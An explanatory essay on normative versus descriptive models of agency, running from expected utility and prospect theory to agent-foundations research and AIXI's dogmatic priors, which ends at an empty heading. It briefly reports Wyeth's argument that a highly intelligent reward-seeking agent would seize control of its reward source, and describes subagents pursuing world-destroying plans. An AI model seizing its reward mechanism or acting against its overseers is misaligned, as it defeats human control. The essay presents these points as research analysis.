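# Normative and descriptive models of agency, and the case for formal theories of intelligent systems

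## What is the difference between a normative and a descriptive model of choice?

A normative model of agency is an account of how an ideal agent should act, and a descriptive model is an account of how real agents behave. The distinction comes from decision theory, the study of choice shared by economists, psychologists, philosophers and statisticians. It is now also used in artificial intelligence research, where some researchers argue that a mathematical theory describing real intelligent systems would be a good route to a theory of how to build them. That argument depends heavily on what "describing" means. Human choice under risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities of the possible results, is a good illustration of what describing involves. An example is choosing whether to buy a lottery ticket that has the odds printed on it.

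### Expected utility

An agent here is a system, such as a person or a machine, whose behaviour we can explain as choosing actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. An outcome is a way things can turn out, such as winning 2,400 pounds. To prefer one option to another is to consider it more worth choosing. Some economists identify preference with choice itself, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice.

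Utility is a number that represents how desirable an outcome is to the agent. For choices without risk, any numbers will do as long as better outcomes get higher ones. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the numbers matter too, because they affect which choice has the highest average utility. Suppose one coin flip is between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second flip's average to 5, so the second flip now looks better.

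The numbers therefore have to represent distances between options, and the usual way to measure these, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, is to ask about lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between it and a certain trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius.

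If a lottery L yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the standard model has the agent choose the option for which this sum is highest.

Why this sum, and not some other quantity that, say, penalises a wide spread of results? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in the 1940s. They started from preferences between lotteries and asked what would have to be true of them. Their axioms, in plain words, are these:

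- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it.
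- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a lottery that gives L with some probability and N otherwise to a lottery that gives M with the same probability and N otherwise. The part that two options share makes no difference to the choice.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all of these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, only choose as if it did.

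So far this is only mathematics. It becomes a normative model when someone adds the claim that a rational agent's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and a descriptive model when someone adds the claim that people's preferences do satisfy them. One argument for the normative claim is that an agent that violates the axioms can be open to a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

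### A pair of choices that no utility function fits

The economist Maurice Allais attacked the descriptive claim in 1953 with hypothetical choices between prizes of one and five million dollars. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky tested a version with smaller sums, also hypothetical, on respondents in Israel. 72 people answered each problem. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family there then had a net income of about 3,000 pounds a month.

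| Problem | Option | Payoffs | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2,500 with probability 0.33; 2,400 with probability 0.66; nothing with probability 0.01 | 18% |
| 1 | B | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2 | C | 2,500 with probability 0.33; nothing with probability 0.67 | 83% |
| 2 | D | 2,400 with probability 0.34; nothing with probability 0.66 | 17% |

Most respondents (61%) chose both B and C. Each choice looks sensible on its own. In problem 1, a slightly bigger prize hardly seems worth the risk of winning nothing. In problem 2, the odds are about the same, so it seems reasonable to choose the bigger prize.

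Suppose that a respondent who chose B and C was maximising expected utility. Since the zero of the scale is arbitrary, set u(0) = 0. Choosing B over A then means

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400)

and subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500).

Choosing C over D means

0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400).

These contradict each other. The derivation assumed nothing about the shape of u, so the contradiction remains even if the respondents were very cautious or a little extra money meant nothing to them. The choices violate the independence axiom. Options A and B share a 0.66 chance of 2,400 pounds, and replacing that shared chance with a 0.66 chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. By independence, this replacement should not change anybody's choice.

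The contradiction disappears if "nothing" is a different outcome, with a different utility, in each of the two problems. This may be reasonable, since walking away with nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 pounds may hurt more than losing a long shot. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever a prediction fails, they can make the theory fit almost any behaviour, and it then predicts very little.

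Other studies have found the same pattern. Slovic and Tversky found it in 17 of 29 subjects in 1974, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports. It also appears among experienced professionals. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a similar pair of problems, in which prizes of $25,000 and $75,000 depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, and 53% of them violated independence. Tversky and Kahneman noted that experimenters had also obtained the effect with real payoffs, which suggests that it is not just a result of people being careless when no money is at stake.

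### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative keeps the idea of a weighted sum and changes both of its ingredients. The value of an outcome depends on whether it is a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually the chooser's present position, and a decision weight takes the place of the probability. In the 1992 version, the value function with its median estimates is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 (−x)^0.88 for losses.

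The exponent makes each further pound count for a little less than the one before, and the factor 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. For gains, the weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

The form is the same for losses, with 0.69 in place of 0.61. The curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flat in the middle, so a change of one percentage point matters much more when it turns 100% into 99% than when it turns 33% into 34%.

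The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student chose repeatedly on a computer between gambles and sure amounts, until the experimenters could find the sure amount the student considered as good as each gamble. The median student treated a 5% chance of $100 as worth $14 and a 95% chance as worth only $78. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was at least $202.

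To apply the theory to a gamble with several possible gains, one ranks them. The weight of a gain is w(chance of getting at least that much) minus w(chance of getting more). In option A, then, the 2,500 pounds gets w(0.33) = 0.334 and the 2,400 pounds gets w(0.99) − w(0.33) = 0.577. With v(2,400) as the unit, v(2,500) is 1.037, and the four options come out as follows:

- A: 0.334 × 1.037 + 0.577 = 0.924
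- B: 1
- C: 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346
- D: w(0.34) = 0.339

B has a higher value than A, and C a higher value than D, which matches the majority's choices. Splitting each comparison in two shows where the reversal comes from. The bigger prize adds about 0.012 to the value of A in problem 1 and of C in problem 2. The extra one per cent chance of nothing subtracts 1 − w(0.99), about 0.088, from A, but only w(0.34) − w(0.33), about 0.005, from C.

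This result is respectable because the parameters come from different people making different choices thirteen years later. But it is fragile, because the gap between C and D is small and Tversky and Kahneman vouched for their curve only between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, which excludes w(0.99). The calculation reproduces the direction of the majority's choices but not the size of the majorities, 82% and 83%.

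### Where the fault lies

The choices of the 61% can be interpreted in two ways, depending on whether we use the same expected utility formula normatively or descriptively. If we use it normatively, at least one of each respondent's two choices was wrong by the formula's standard, and that standard still holds. If we use it descriptively, the respondents did nothing wrong and the formula made a false prediction.

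People have used expected utility theory as both a norm and a description of choice, often at once. Tversky and Kahneman recalled that it had been the dominant model of both kinds for several decades, and Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that neoclassical economists use it to explain, predict and prescribe choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the theory still has wide support as a norm, but that researchers no longer generally regard it as an adequate description.

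Economists who keep expected utility theory as a description usually concede that individuals deviate from it, but argue that anyone who deviates too far will lose money to somebody who does not, so the market will settle roughly where the model predicts. This argument uses the model's merits as a norm to support it as a description. Tversky and Kahneman were not persuaded, because their evidence suggested that people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment without learning to weight probabilities linearly. They offered prospect theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory". It would make an odd norm, since few people would advise a friend to treat a one per cent risk of getting nothing as if it were nearly nine per cent. Because the theory is descriptive, a person who chooses B and D, as a consistent maximiser of expected utility might, has done nothing wrong, but their choice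 is a small piece of evidence against it.

Normative models can also be criticized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* covers theorists who reject parts of expected utility as requirements of rationality, and some of them would say that choosing B and C can be perfectly reasonable. They have to argue for that claim, because the number of people who choose B and C may be a reason to ask whether independence is a good axiom, but it can't settle the question.

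The two standards can also conflict within a single model. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of payoff, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level. Choosing a dominated option looks like an error, yet the 1979 version of prospect theory allowed it unless one assumed that people first discard obviously dominated options. The 1992 version always obeys dominance, but Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that it therefore cannot explain why people sometimes choose a dominated option when the problem disguises the dominance.

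### Advice for real choosers

Even if one accepts independence as a norm and accepts that people violate it, it isn't obvious how to advise a particular person facing a hard decision. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988) treated this as a third activity, prescriptive analysis, which helps real decision makers, with their limitations, to choose better. They judged a descriptive model by how well it matches observed choices, a normative model by whether it is an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model by whether it helps people.

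In their main example, researchers asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 10 die during the treatment, 30 are dead by the end of the first year and 62 by the end of the fifth. For treatment B the figures are 0, 21 and 74. When the researchers gave the figures as deaths, 61% preferred B, but only 37% did when they gave the same outcomes as numbers of survivors. An adviser can learn from this result that the wording of a question may decide the answer.

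Bell and colleagues then showed what an adviser might do about it. The adviser describes an urn with 100 balls, each marked with what happens to the patient under A and under B. The balls can be marked so that 78 of them have the same result for both treatments. Independence allows the adviser to set those aside, leaving 22. Under A, 10 of these mean death during treatment and 12 mean survival beyond five years. Under B, one means death within the first year and 21 mean death between the first year and the fifth. The adviser then makes A slightly worse and B slightly better, and asks whether the patient would give up a certainty of living between one and five years for an even chance of dying in treatment or living past five. A patient who says yes has a reason to choose A.

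The adviser has combined a normative axiom with a descriptive finding about wording, and has added a way of making the choice easier to think about, which is neither normative nor descriptive. This may still go wrong if the patient replies that she would be tormented by knowing what the other treatment would have done for her, a feeling the adviser removed from the problem along with the 78 balls. Bell and colleagues took this reply seriously, and acknowledged that they had no statistics from real decisions to show that people trained in such methods end up better off.

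### Formal and constructive theories

A formal theory has mathematical definitions from which one can prove results. Normative and descriptive theories can each be formal or informal. Expected utility theory is a formal normative theory, and prospect theory is a formal descriptive one. In an appendix to the 1992 paper, Tversky and Kahneman proved which conditions on a person's preferences are necessary and sufficient for prospect theory to hold for that person.

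A constructive theory tells a builder how to obtain a system with stated properties. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is formal but not constructive. An engineer who wants a machine whose preferences satisfy the four axioms learns from the theorem that such a machine would rank lotteries by the expected utility of some function u, and that she could measure u by offering the machine lotteries, as in the holiday example. She does not learn how to make a machine that can compare any two lotteries, how to give it a particular utility function, or how to make it find the best of a billion options in time to act. The theorem assumes that a decision maker can always compare options coherently, an assumption Bell and colleagues called "mind boggling".

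A decision analyst begins by asking a client to make a few simple comparisons, points out where the answers conflict, and has the client revise them. The analyst builds up probabilities and utilities piece by piece until there are enough to calculate with. This is a method for making the client's choices more consistent, though there is no proof that it will work.

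## How is the distinction drawn for agents in general?

The respondents in the lottery experiments were people, who undoubtedly make choices. Researchers who study agents in general also consider bacteria, markets, computer programs and machines that don't exist yet, so they have to ask what counts as an agent as well as how it chooses. Most of them publish on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and call their field agent foundations. They do conceptual and mathematical research on what agents are and how they work, and most hope it will help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

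### One good design, or facts about every design

Wentworth (2019), in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, gave two reasons why people working on AI safety might want a theory of agency. One is to design an artificial agent that performs well in as many environments as possible and keeps its goals when it modifies itself. The other is to get an AI to understand people as agents, which requires explaining how a thing made of atoms can want something and how to infer what it wants from physical observations.

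Wentworth noticed that researchers look for different theorems depending on which of these aims they have in mind. A designer needs an existence proof:

there is a system that has property P.

A describer needs a characterisation:

every system that has property P also has property Q.

Sorting is an example from computer science. Merge sort, which compares items two at a time, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons to put 1,000 items in order. This is an existence result, and a programmer can use the procedure immediately. Mathematicians can also prove that every procedure of this kind needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. This second result doesn't give the programmer anything to run, but it applies to all such programs, including those not yet written.

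The designer wants P to be as strong as possible, because P is what she gets, and it doesn't matter to her if most agents lack it. The describer wants P to be weak and realistic, because the theorem applies only to systems that have P, and a strong P would exclude most of the systems he wants to describe.

Wentworth's example was logical induction, a method by which a reasoner with finite resources can form sensible beliefs about mathematical statements. He considered it a major step towards designing agents with strong properties. It does little to describe the agents we already have, since bacteria, cats and (more debatably) humans probably don't contain anything like it.

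He sorted research questions in the same way. Designers mainly ask how an agent can make a successor that keeps its goals, while describers mainly ask whether anything that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. Both need to know how an agent can model a world larger than itself, and where the boundary between the agent and the world lies. Wentworth thought that AI safety needed descriptive theory to find out what humans value, and design theory to build an AI that can copy and modify itself without losing those values.

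Whether a theorem is normative or descriptive depends on whether people claim that agents ought to have property P or that real agents do have it, not on the theorem's form. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a characterisation, because it is about every agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, yet people now use it mainly as a norm. Descriptive work also needs existence results, because proving that a single counterexample exists is enough to refute a characterisation.

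### Two branches of research

*Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (MacDermott, 2023) introduced the words "normative" and "descriptive" to this discussion. MacDermott thought that agent foundations was splitting into two bodies of work with different aims.

Researchers in the normative branch try to work out how to build an ideal agent in principle. MacDermott summed up this work as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI". AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer could run, and an embedded agent is one that is part of the world it acts on. MacDermott placed decision theory, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism in this branch. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that cannot form a precise probability for everything and instead reason with sets of probability distributions.

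Researchers in the descriptive branch try to understand agents that already exist. MacDermott included *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, a series in which Wentworth tries to derive actions, observations and goals from a low-level causal model of the world. He also included shard theory, an informal account of how training gives people and AI systems goals that become active in particular situations. His other examples were Andrew Critch's work on the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, and *Discovering Agents*, a paper on how to recognise an agent from its behaviour.

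The most ambitious hope for descriptive theories is that they could help with alignment by letting researchers work out a system's goals, if it has any, from a description that doesn't mention agency, such as the numbers inside a neural network or a model of all the cells in a squirrel. Researchers could also find the system's world model, the information inside it that lets it predict the effects of its actions. Developers could then check whether an AI had the goals they intended, and perhaps change them. A more modest hope, which MacDermott attributed to shard theory, is to understand agents well enough to influence which goals form during training.

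On the normative side, some researchers hope that the ideal agent will be much easier to understand than real ones, and that understanding it will provide most of the insight. A bolder hope was once to understand the ideal well enough to assemble an aligned AI by hand, "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". MacDermott reported that this hope had faded because mainstream AI was advancing so quickly that the slow route would take too long. Researchers in both branches also hope to learn general facts, such as whether every intelligent thing must be an agent.

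These are what researchers hope for, and MacDermott did not claim that either branch had achieved its aim. A reader with the username DragonGod replied that research in the normative branch was probably mostly misguided.

### Four problems for an agent inside its world

MacDermott took his list of normative problems from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper introduces the problems with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is a good model of Alexei. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, can change herself, and is made of the same kind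 of parts as everything else.

Emmy's first problem is decision theory, or how to compare actions when the action she will take is another fact about the world. Suppose she can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and she cares only about money. She should take the $10. But if she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $5, she assigns zero probability to taking the $10. The usual way to calculate what she would get by taking the $10 involves dividing by that probability, and division by zero is undefined.

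A program that chooses by looking for proofs can do worse, and take the $5 for a logically valid reason. Suppose that the program searches for a proof of this statement:

P: if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0.

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. We would not expect it to find one, since P looks false. But suppose that a proof exists:

1. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.
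2. The first half of P is then true, because the program takes $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement whose first part is false counts as true, and it is false that the program takes the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program can establish this much by reasoning about its own code.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can prove P.

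So P does have a proof, and a program that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. Making the agent a little uncertain about its own behaviour often doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant described an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps choosing left for a reason unrelated to the paths.

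The second problem is embedded world-models. A standard Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with its observations. Emmy can't store even one complete description of a world that contains her, so the true world is not on her list, and many of the mathematical guarantees for Bayesian reasoning no longer hold. She also needs models of the same world at several levels of detail. She may discover that she has defined her goal in terms of things that do not exist.

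Robust delegation is the problem an agent faces when it makes a more intelligent successor or turns itself into one. The agent has to make sure that the successor will not use its intelligence against the agent, even though the agent cannot foresee everything the successor will think of. The successor has to learn the goals of an agent that is less intelligent and not entirely consistent.

The last problem, subsystem alignment, arises because parts of an agent may have goals of their own. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself to make money, and that part may suggest plans that make money but destroy the world. An agent can also create such a part by accident if it searches a large range of possible solutions and settles on one that itself pursues a goal.

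Demski and Garrabrant warned that the four problems overlap. For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, which makes it unclear what the agent controls.

### The modeller's problems

An agent like Emmy, or her designer, would have to solve these problems to achieve her goals. MacDermott pointed out that someone trying to understand a physical system as an agent has other problems. He suggested five, four of which correspond to problems in *Embedded Agency*.

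| Normative problem | What the agent or its designer must work out | Descriptive problem | What the modeller must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How to compare actions when the choice is part of the world | I/O (input and output) channels | Which physical events are the system's observations and actions |
| Embedded world-models | How to model a world that is too big to store | Internal components | What agents contain, such as goals and world models, and how these work mathematically |
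| Robust delegation | How to make sure that a successor has the right goals | Future agents | How an agent is related to its later self or its successors, and how far goals carry over |
| Subsystem alignment | How to keep the parts from working against the whole | Subagents and superagents | When the parts of an agent, or a group of agents, form an agent, and how their goals are related |
| (none) | | Identifying agents | Which parts of the world contain agents, and how accurate our models of them are |

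The pairs correspond only roughly. In the first row, the modeller has a much greater need to define actions and observations in physical terms. It is mostly the normative theorist who asks whether an agent should consider only what its action would cause, or also what the action would be evidence for. Both face the question of which parts of the world to count as the same agent. Emmy faces it when another robot runs an exact copy of her program, and a biologist faces it when looking at a colony of cells.

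Identifying agents is a problem only for descriptive modelling. The designer of an ideal agent specifies its possible actions and its goal, then asks how it should act. The answer does not depend on whether anything in nature fits the specification. Someone modelling real agents starts with molecules or the numbers in a network, and has to identify the agent and its goal from these. The modeller also has to ask how close real agents come to the ideal, and whether the model will be as accurate as those of physics or only a rough guide, like those of economics.

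This gap in the table is smaller than it looks, because the agent a designer builds will need to identify other agents, even if she doesn't need to identify her own. In robust delegation, the successor has to learn the goals of the agent that made it, so it must tell which of that agent's actions reflect a goal and which are mistakes.

### A bacterium looking for sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If the concentration of sugar has been rising over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often. It therefore swims for longer when it is going the right way, and on average it moves towards the sugar.

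A normative theorist would take the goal as given, say to absorb as much sugar as possible, and ask how such a small swimmer ought to behave:

- If thousands of identical cells follow the same rule and use up the same sugar, should a cell choose as if it were choosing for all of them?
- What is the most useful thing to remember about the surroundings, given that there is room for very little?
- When the cell divides, what should it pass on so that its descendants go on finding sugar?
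- How can it keep a virus from taking over its machinery?

A descriptive theorist would not assume that the bacterium has a goal:

- Is the sensor on the cell's surface part of the agent, or part of the world that the agent observes?
- Does anything inside the cell represent the direction of the sugar, or is there only a chemical reaction that happens to have useful effects?
- Are the two daughter cells the same agent as the parent?
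- Is the colony an agent?
- If the cell also swims towards a useless chemical that fits the same sensor, is its goal to get sugar, or to keep the sensor occupied?
- Does calling it an agent help us to predict anything that the chemistry doesn't?

The same calculation can serve as a norm or as a description. Suppose a theorist calculates the best possible rate of tumbling for a bacterium, and the real rate is different. The difference means that the bacterium swims badly if the model is a norm, but that the model is wrong if it is a description. Most biologists would suspect that the model had left something out, such as the energy used in swimming, before they concluded that the bacterium swims badly.

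### Research that fits neither side neatly

MacDermott later wrote that he was not convinced that his division corresponded to a real boundary, and some research does not fit it well. For example, the *Ideal agent* wiki page from Dovetail, a research group that studies AI agents mathematically, suggests that the most natural way to define agents may be by contrast with an ideal one. The page gives several possible ideals, such as the best agent that a computer could run, or the best one given a simplified world model. Such a definition is meant to describe agents, but it measures them against a norm. Similarly, an astronomer can describe an orbit by how far it departs from a circle without thinking that planets ought to move in circles.

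Other research is descriptive in aim but not in method. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) wrote that he was trying to understand a real phenomenon, powerful agents, by reading mathematics, thinking and proving theorems. He saw no use for experiments, because powerful agents did not exist yet and existing AI models did not display what he wanted to understand. He compared his work to the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing and others developed without experiments.

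Altair's theory is still descriptive, because it would be wrong if powerful agents appeared and behaved differently. But until such agents appear, there is no behaviour to compare it with, so his work looks much like a normative theorist's. An anonymous commenter objected that humans and current AI models exist and are agents to some degree, and asked why anyone should trust a theory that explained nothing about either. Another commenter, aysja, replied that thought and mathematics had produced many of the most important concepts in science, including Turing machines and information theory. This is a good defence of armchair work as a source of theories, but it doesn't answer the objection. A descriptive theorist also has to find out which of those theories are true of real agents, and theorems alone can't show that.

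The ideal agent itself can be used to make predictions. AIXI is the model for everything on the normative side of MacDermott's division, but Cole Wyeth, who also works on agent foundations, used AIXI for prediction in *Modeling versus Implementation*. He argued that a very intelligent agent pursuing a reward signal would probably seize control of whatever produces the signal. Wyeth called this use of a theory modelling and contrasted it with implementation, where researchers hope to eventually turn the theory into a working program. His distinction is about what people do with a theory, so it cuts across MacDermott's.

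A commenter suggested that modelling and implementation are the ends of a spectrum. Researchers at the implementation end prove theorems about the exact code that an AI runs, while those at the modelling end prove theorems about something like AIXI and argue that real AI systems will be similar in the relevant respects. Wyeth was fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict that an alignment plan would fail. He thought it much harder to show that a plan would succeed, because the model would have to stay accurate through vast increases in intelligence.

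Wyeth also wrote that MIRI had intended to build agents based on its theory, and Wentworth had similarly placed most of its researchers on the design side. Another commenter disagreed, saying that the researchers had mainly wanted to become less confused, with building a safe AI as a possible result much later. If so, "design" is a misleading name for their work, although they were still asking how an ideal agent should reason.

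### Other ways to divide the field

In their discussion *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (November 2023), Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott wanted the field to include more than MIRI's older work, which drew mainly on decision theory and logic. Every theory leaves out some detail, and Ammann argued that nobody knows in advance which details of agency are safe to leave out, so it is better to study agency from several angles. She wanted researchers to share a fairly narrow set of questions but use a wide range of methods. The three also considered renaming the field, for example to "agent mechanics".

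Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, organised the subject by academic discipline. He argued that when economists, biologists and engineers attribute memory or an understanding of other minds to a system, they are choosing a compressed description because it predicts well in their context, rather than discovering an inherent property of the system. The same bacterium might then be an agent for one purpose and not for another, which would change the problem of identifying agents.

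Whether the normative and descriptive branches will stay separate depends partly on what kind of theory is possible for real agents, whose time and computing power are limited. Wyeth argued in *We are confused about agency* that expected utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents, but that there may be no equally clean theory for limited ones. He compared agency to life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and a great variety of mechanisms. One critic replied that the anomalies in expected utility theory suggest that a much better theory remains to be found. Another argued that a theory of limited agents should become a theory of unlimited ones as the limits disappear, much as successful new theories in science tend to contain the old ones as special cases. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory of limited agents would have this property, but said this is no evidence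 that one exists. If his critics are right, a single theory could serve both branches, with the ideal agent as its limiting case. Wyeth's view implies that describing real agents will require several theories for different aspects of agency, and that adding limits to the ideal can't be expected to produce them all.

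## What does a theory of the ideal agent give someone who wants to build one?

Normative theorists have defined ideal agents and ideal reasoners in several ways. Someone who wants to build an agent can ask whether she could turn each definition into a working program and, if not, whether it would still help her. AIXI cannot run on any computer. Logical induction could, but it would take impractically long to produce anything useful. A bounded-optimal agent can, by definition, run on the builder's computer, but she may never find the program.

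### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It is meant to learn to act well in any environment that a computer could simulate, and it interacts with its environment in steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. If it cares equally about all rewards up to a final step m, it chooses the aₜ that maximises

Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

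where

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over every program p that outputs e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

The parts of the formula are as follows:

- Each program p is a possible environment, which takes actions as input and gives percepts as output. It runs on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program.
- |p| is the length of the program in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight 2^(−|p|), so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.
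- ξ is the total weight of the programs that fit a whole sequence of actions and percepts. The percepts before step t have already happened, so any program that would have produced different ones drops out. This is how AIXI learns.
- The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end.
- The sums average over the percepts that might come next, and the maxima pick the best action after each of them. A chess player does something similar when she considers every reply to her move and her best answer to each.

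Suppose, for example, that AIXI faces a box with two buttons, and that only two programs fit what it has seen so far. Program A is 3 bits long and program B is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 once we scale them to add up to 1. The left button pays 0.5 under both programs. The right button pays 0.9 under A, but under B it breaks the box, which then pays nothing ever again. The expected rewards for one press are

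- left: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5
- right: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72

so AIXI presses the right button. If it receives 0.9, it can rule out B, and it goes on pressing the right button. The decision is the same with a hundred presses left, because both figures are then a hundred times larger.

The real calculation is impossible because it involves infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce the required output. AIXI also assumes a boundary between itself and the world, like the one between Alexei and his video game. Every environment it considers is a computer program, and AIXI is not computable, so none of these environments contains AIXI. As MacDermott pointed out, this is why AIXI avoids the four problems of embedded agency.

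### A bad choice of programming language

A builder who tries to approximate AIXI has to choose a universal machine, which amounts to choosing the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose that in another language program B takes 3 bits and program A takes 5. The weights swap, so the expected reward from the right button falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AIXI presses the left one. Since the left button gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, AIXI never learns which of them is true. If A is true, it keeps getting 0.5 when it could have had 0.9.

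The choice of programming language hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions. Translating a program into another language adds at most a fixed number of bits to its length, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a badly chosen universal machine can make AIXI follow any computable rule for choosing actions, however foolish, as long as AIXI expects the rule to earn more than some small reward ε. The machine determines AIXI's prior, which is the weight it initially gives to each possible environment. Leike and Hutter's machine gives a large share of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the rule, but gives no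 reward ever again once AIXI breaks it. If ε is 0.01, this environment has about 99% of the weight. AIXI then expects a reward of less than 0.01 from breaking the rule, on a scale where the maximum is 1, so it keeps following the rule and never gets evidence that breaking it would be safe. Leike and Hutter called this a dogmatic prior.

In their example, an agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only a third of the digits right, while tossing a coin would get half. Another of their priors, for agents with a finite lifetime, is based on a machine where every program begins with a string of random bits. These bits determine at each step whether the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions. AIXI therefore expects the same reward from either action, so what it does depends entirely on how the builder breaks ties. *Nonparametric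 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from acting at all.

These machines are contrived, and a builder would not choose one on purpose, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. One might require that a good machine's programs also run on the new machine with only a few extra bits, but the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7, so it would pass. One could also require a short translation in the other direction, but as Leike and Hutter noted, someone still has to decide which machine is the good one.

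The results also undermine the claim that AIXI is ideal. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent has this property, because for any agent and any rival, some environment rewards the agent's choice and punishes the rival's. AIXI also has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. But this is guaranteed only if the measure uses the same universal machine as the agent. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

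The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. In the box example, the agent would eventually press the right button, which is good if A is true but disastrous if B is. Leike and Hutter described an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, but it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because no action inside the trap is better than any other.

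A builder can learn from AIXI's failures even though it does not give her a program. The argument about dogmatic priors applies to every agent that learns by weighing up a rich enough set of possible environments, including some agents that can run on real computers. If she builds one, she should check whether its initial weights could stop it from ever trying the action that would correct them.

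### Logical induction

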